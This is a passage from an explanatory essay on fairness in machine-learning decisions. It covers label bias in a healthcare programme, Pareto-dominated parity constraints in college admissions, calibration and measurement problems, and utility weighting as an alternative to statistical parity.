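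These records also have label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues, who first studied the programme, found that medical cost is a poor measure of medical need. Among patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions. The labels therefore understate black patients' need, and parity makes the error worse by giving them fewer places. The recovery results of Wick and colleagues and of Blum and Stangl do not apply here because they assume equal true rates, and true need differs between the groups. Predicting health instead of cost addresses the problem directly.

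Baumann's (2025) doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. Poe and El Mestari (2023) go further, arguing that research on fair machine learning rests on fallacious reasoning because it fails to treat the conflict between accurate outcomes and similar outcomes across groups as an external constraint.

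### Policies that everyone would reject

A college may value diversity as well as graduation rates, so a lower graduation rate alone is not a decisive argument against a constraint. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, therefore ask whether a constrained policy is Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy does better on both goals. They prove that it almost always is under several causal definitions of fairness. One of these definitions would require the college in their example to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

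Their theorem does not cover statistical parity, and the later work explains why. If the college ranks applicants within each group the same way regardless of the weight it gives to diversity, every undominated policy has one threshold per group. With two groups, the fixed number of places and statistical parity together determine the two thresholds, so some undominated policy may satisfy both constraints.

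Conditional statistical parity has the same problem, because it requires equal rates in every stratum and two thresholds generally cannot achieve that in several strata at once. Suppose a college has 160 places for 400 applicants. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants from state schools and 100 from private schools. Each applicant has either a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of graduating. Among state school applicants, 60 in A and 40 in B have the higher chance. Among private school applicants, 20 in A and 40 in B do.

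| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a 0.9 chance | 80 | 80 | 144 |
| Best policy under conditional statistical parity | 80 | 80 | 132 |
| First policy, with one place moved from A to B | 79 | 81 | 143.4 |

The third policy results in more graduates and more students from group B than the second, so anyone who cares only about those two goals would prefer it. But someone might also care about treating the two groups equally within each type of school, which the comparison doesn't take into account. The proof shows that conditional statistical parity is a poor way to pursue the first two goals, but it doesn't rule out other reasons to want it.

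### When the risk score is the problem

The case for a single threshold assumes that the scores are good estimates of each person's risk, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose half of the applicants from a mostly black district have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the other half have a 0.45 chance. A bank that looks only at the district gives all of them a score of 0.7, which is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.8, it refuses everyone, including the half with a 0.95 chance of repaying. The disparity in approval rates is then a sign of discrimination, even though the bank applies the same threshold to all applicants.

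Careless measurement can have a similar effect. When *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* simulates imprecise records of Asian patients' age and weight, the patients' risk estimates move towards the average, and the share above the screening threshold rises from 81% to 97%. The scores remain calibrated, but many people get a test they don't need. The property tax assessments that Smith and colleagues studied have the same problem.

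In these cases, better predictions help the people the scores had harmed. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from applying one threshold to everyone's true risk. It proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier departs less, overall and within each group. This removes the conflict between accuracy and fairness only for people who accept the single threshold as the standard of fairness. The recorded outcomes must also be right, because a model that gets better at predicting biased arrests also reproduces the bias more closely.

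Closing a gap in approval rates between groups removes errors if the groups are equally qualified and the labels are biased, but adds errors if the labels are sound and the groups' risks differ. The classifier's approval rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as victims' reports or counts of chronic conditions.

### Utility instead of parity

Some of the harm that accuracy misses comes from weighting all errors equally. The decision-maker can fix that directly by maximising utility instead, as in the diabetes example.

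The decision-maker can include diversity or redress in the same way. Nilforoshan and colleagues score each college applicant as

chance of graduating + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the group the college wants more of, 0 if not)

where λ is the value of admitting one more student from that group, measured in graduates. With λ = 0.1, the college would admit a student from that group with a 0.6 chance of graduating ahead of another student with a 0.65 chance.

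A parity constraint also adjusts the value placed on a loan according to the applicant's group, but nobody chooses the adjustment. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the best thresholds under parity were 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B instead of 0.5 for both. A lender would make the same decisions if it valued each loan to someone in B at 0.1 more than its ordinary worth and each loan to someone in A at 0.1 less. Under conditional statistical parity, the adjustments differ between strata and favour whichever group would otherwise have the lower approval rate in that stratum. A lender that would not defend these adjustments openly has a reason to doubt the constraint.

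Choosing λ is hard, however, and people will disagree about it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends treating the choice as a policy decision and cites surveys that asked a diverse sample of Americans how programmes should balance competing goals. Putting a weight on group membership also faces the same legal obstacles as setting different thresholds for different groups.

Parity may also serve aims that predictions of individual outcomes leave out. The 2018 version of the same work accepts that different lending standards could improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and that a diverse student body may benefit all students. But these reasons to favour a group need not lead to equal rates. In the care programme, parity would mean enrolling 113 black patients, while a hospital that wanted to help black patients more would enrol more than 205.

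A better argument for parity is that outsiders can check it without knowing who repaid. A regulator can verify a bank's utility calculation only if it trusts the bank's risk scores, labels and stated costs, and the bank has an interest in all three. A constraint that sometimes leads to worse decisions may therefore be preferable to discretion that nobody can audit, especially where past decisions give reason to suspect the labels.
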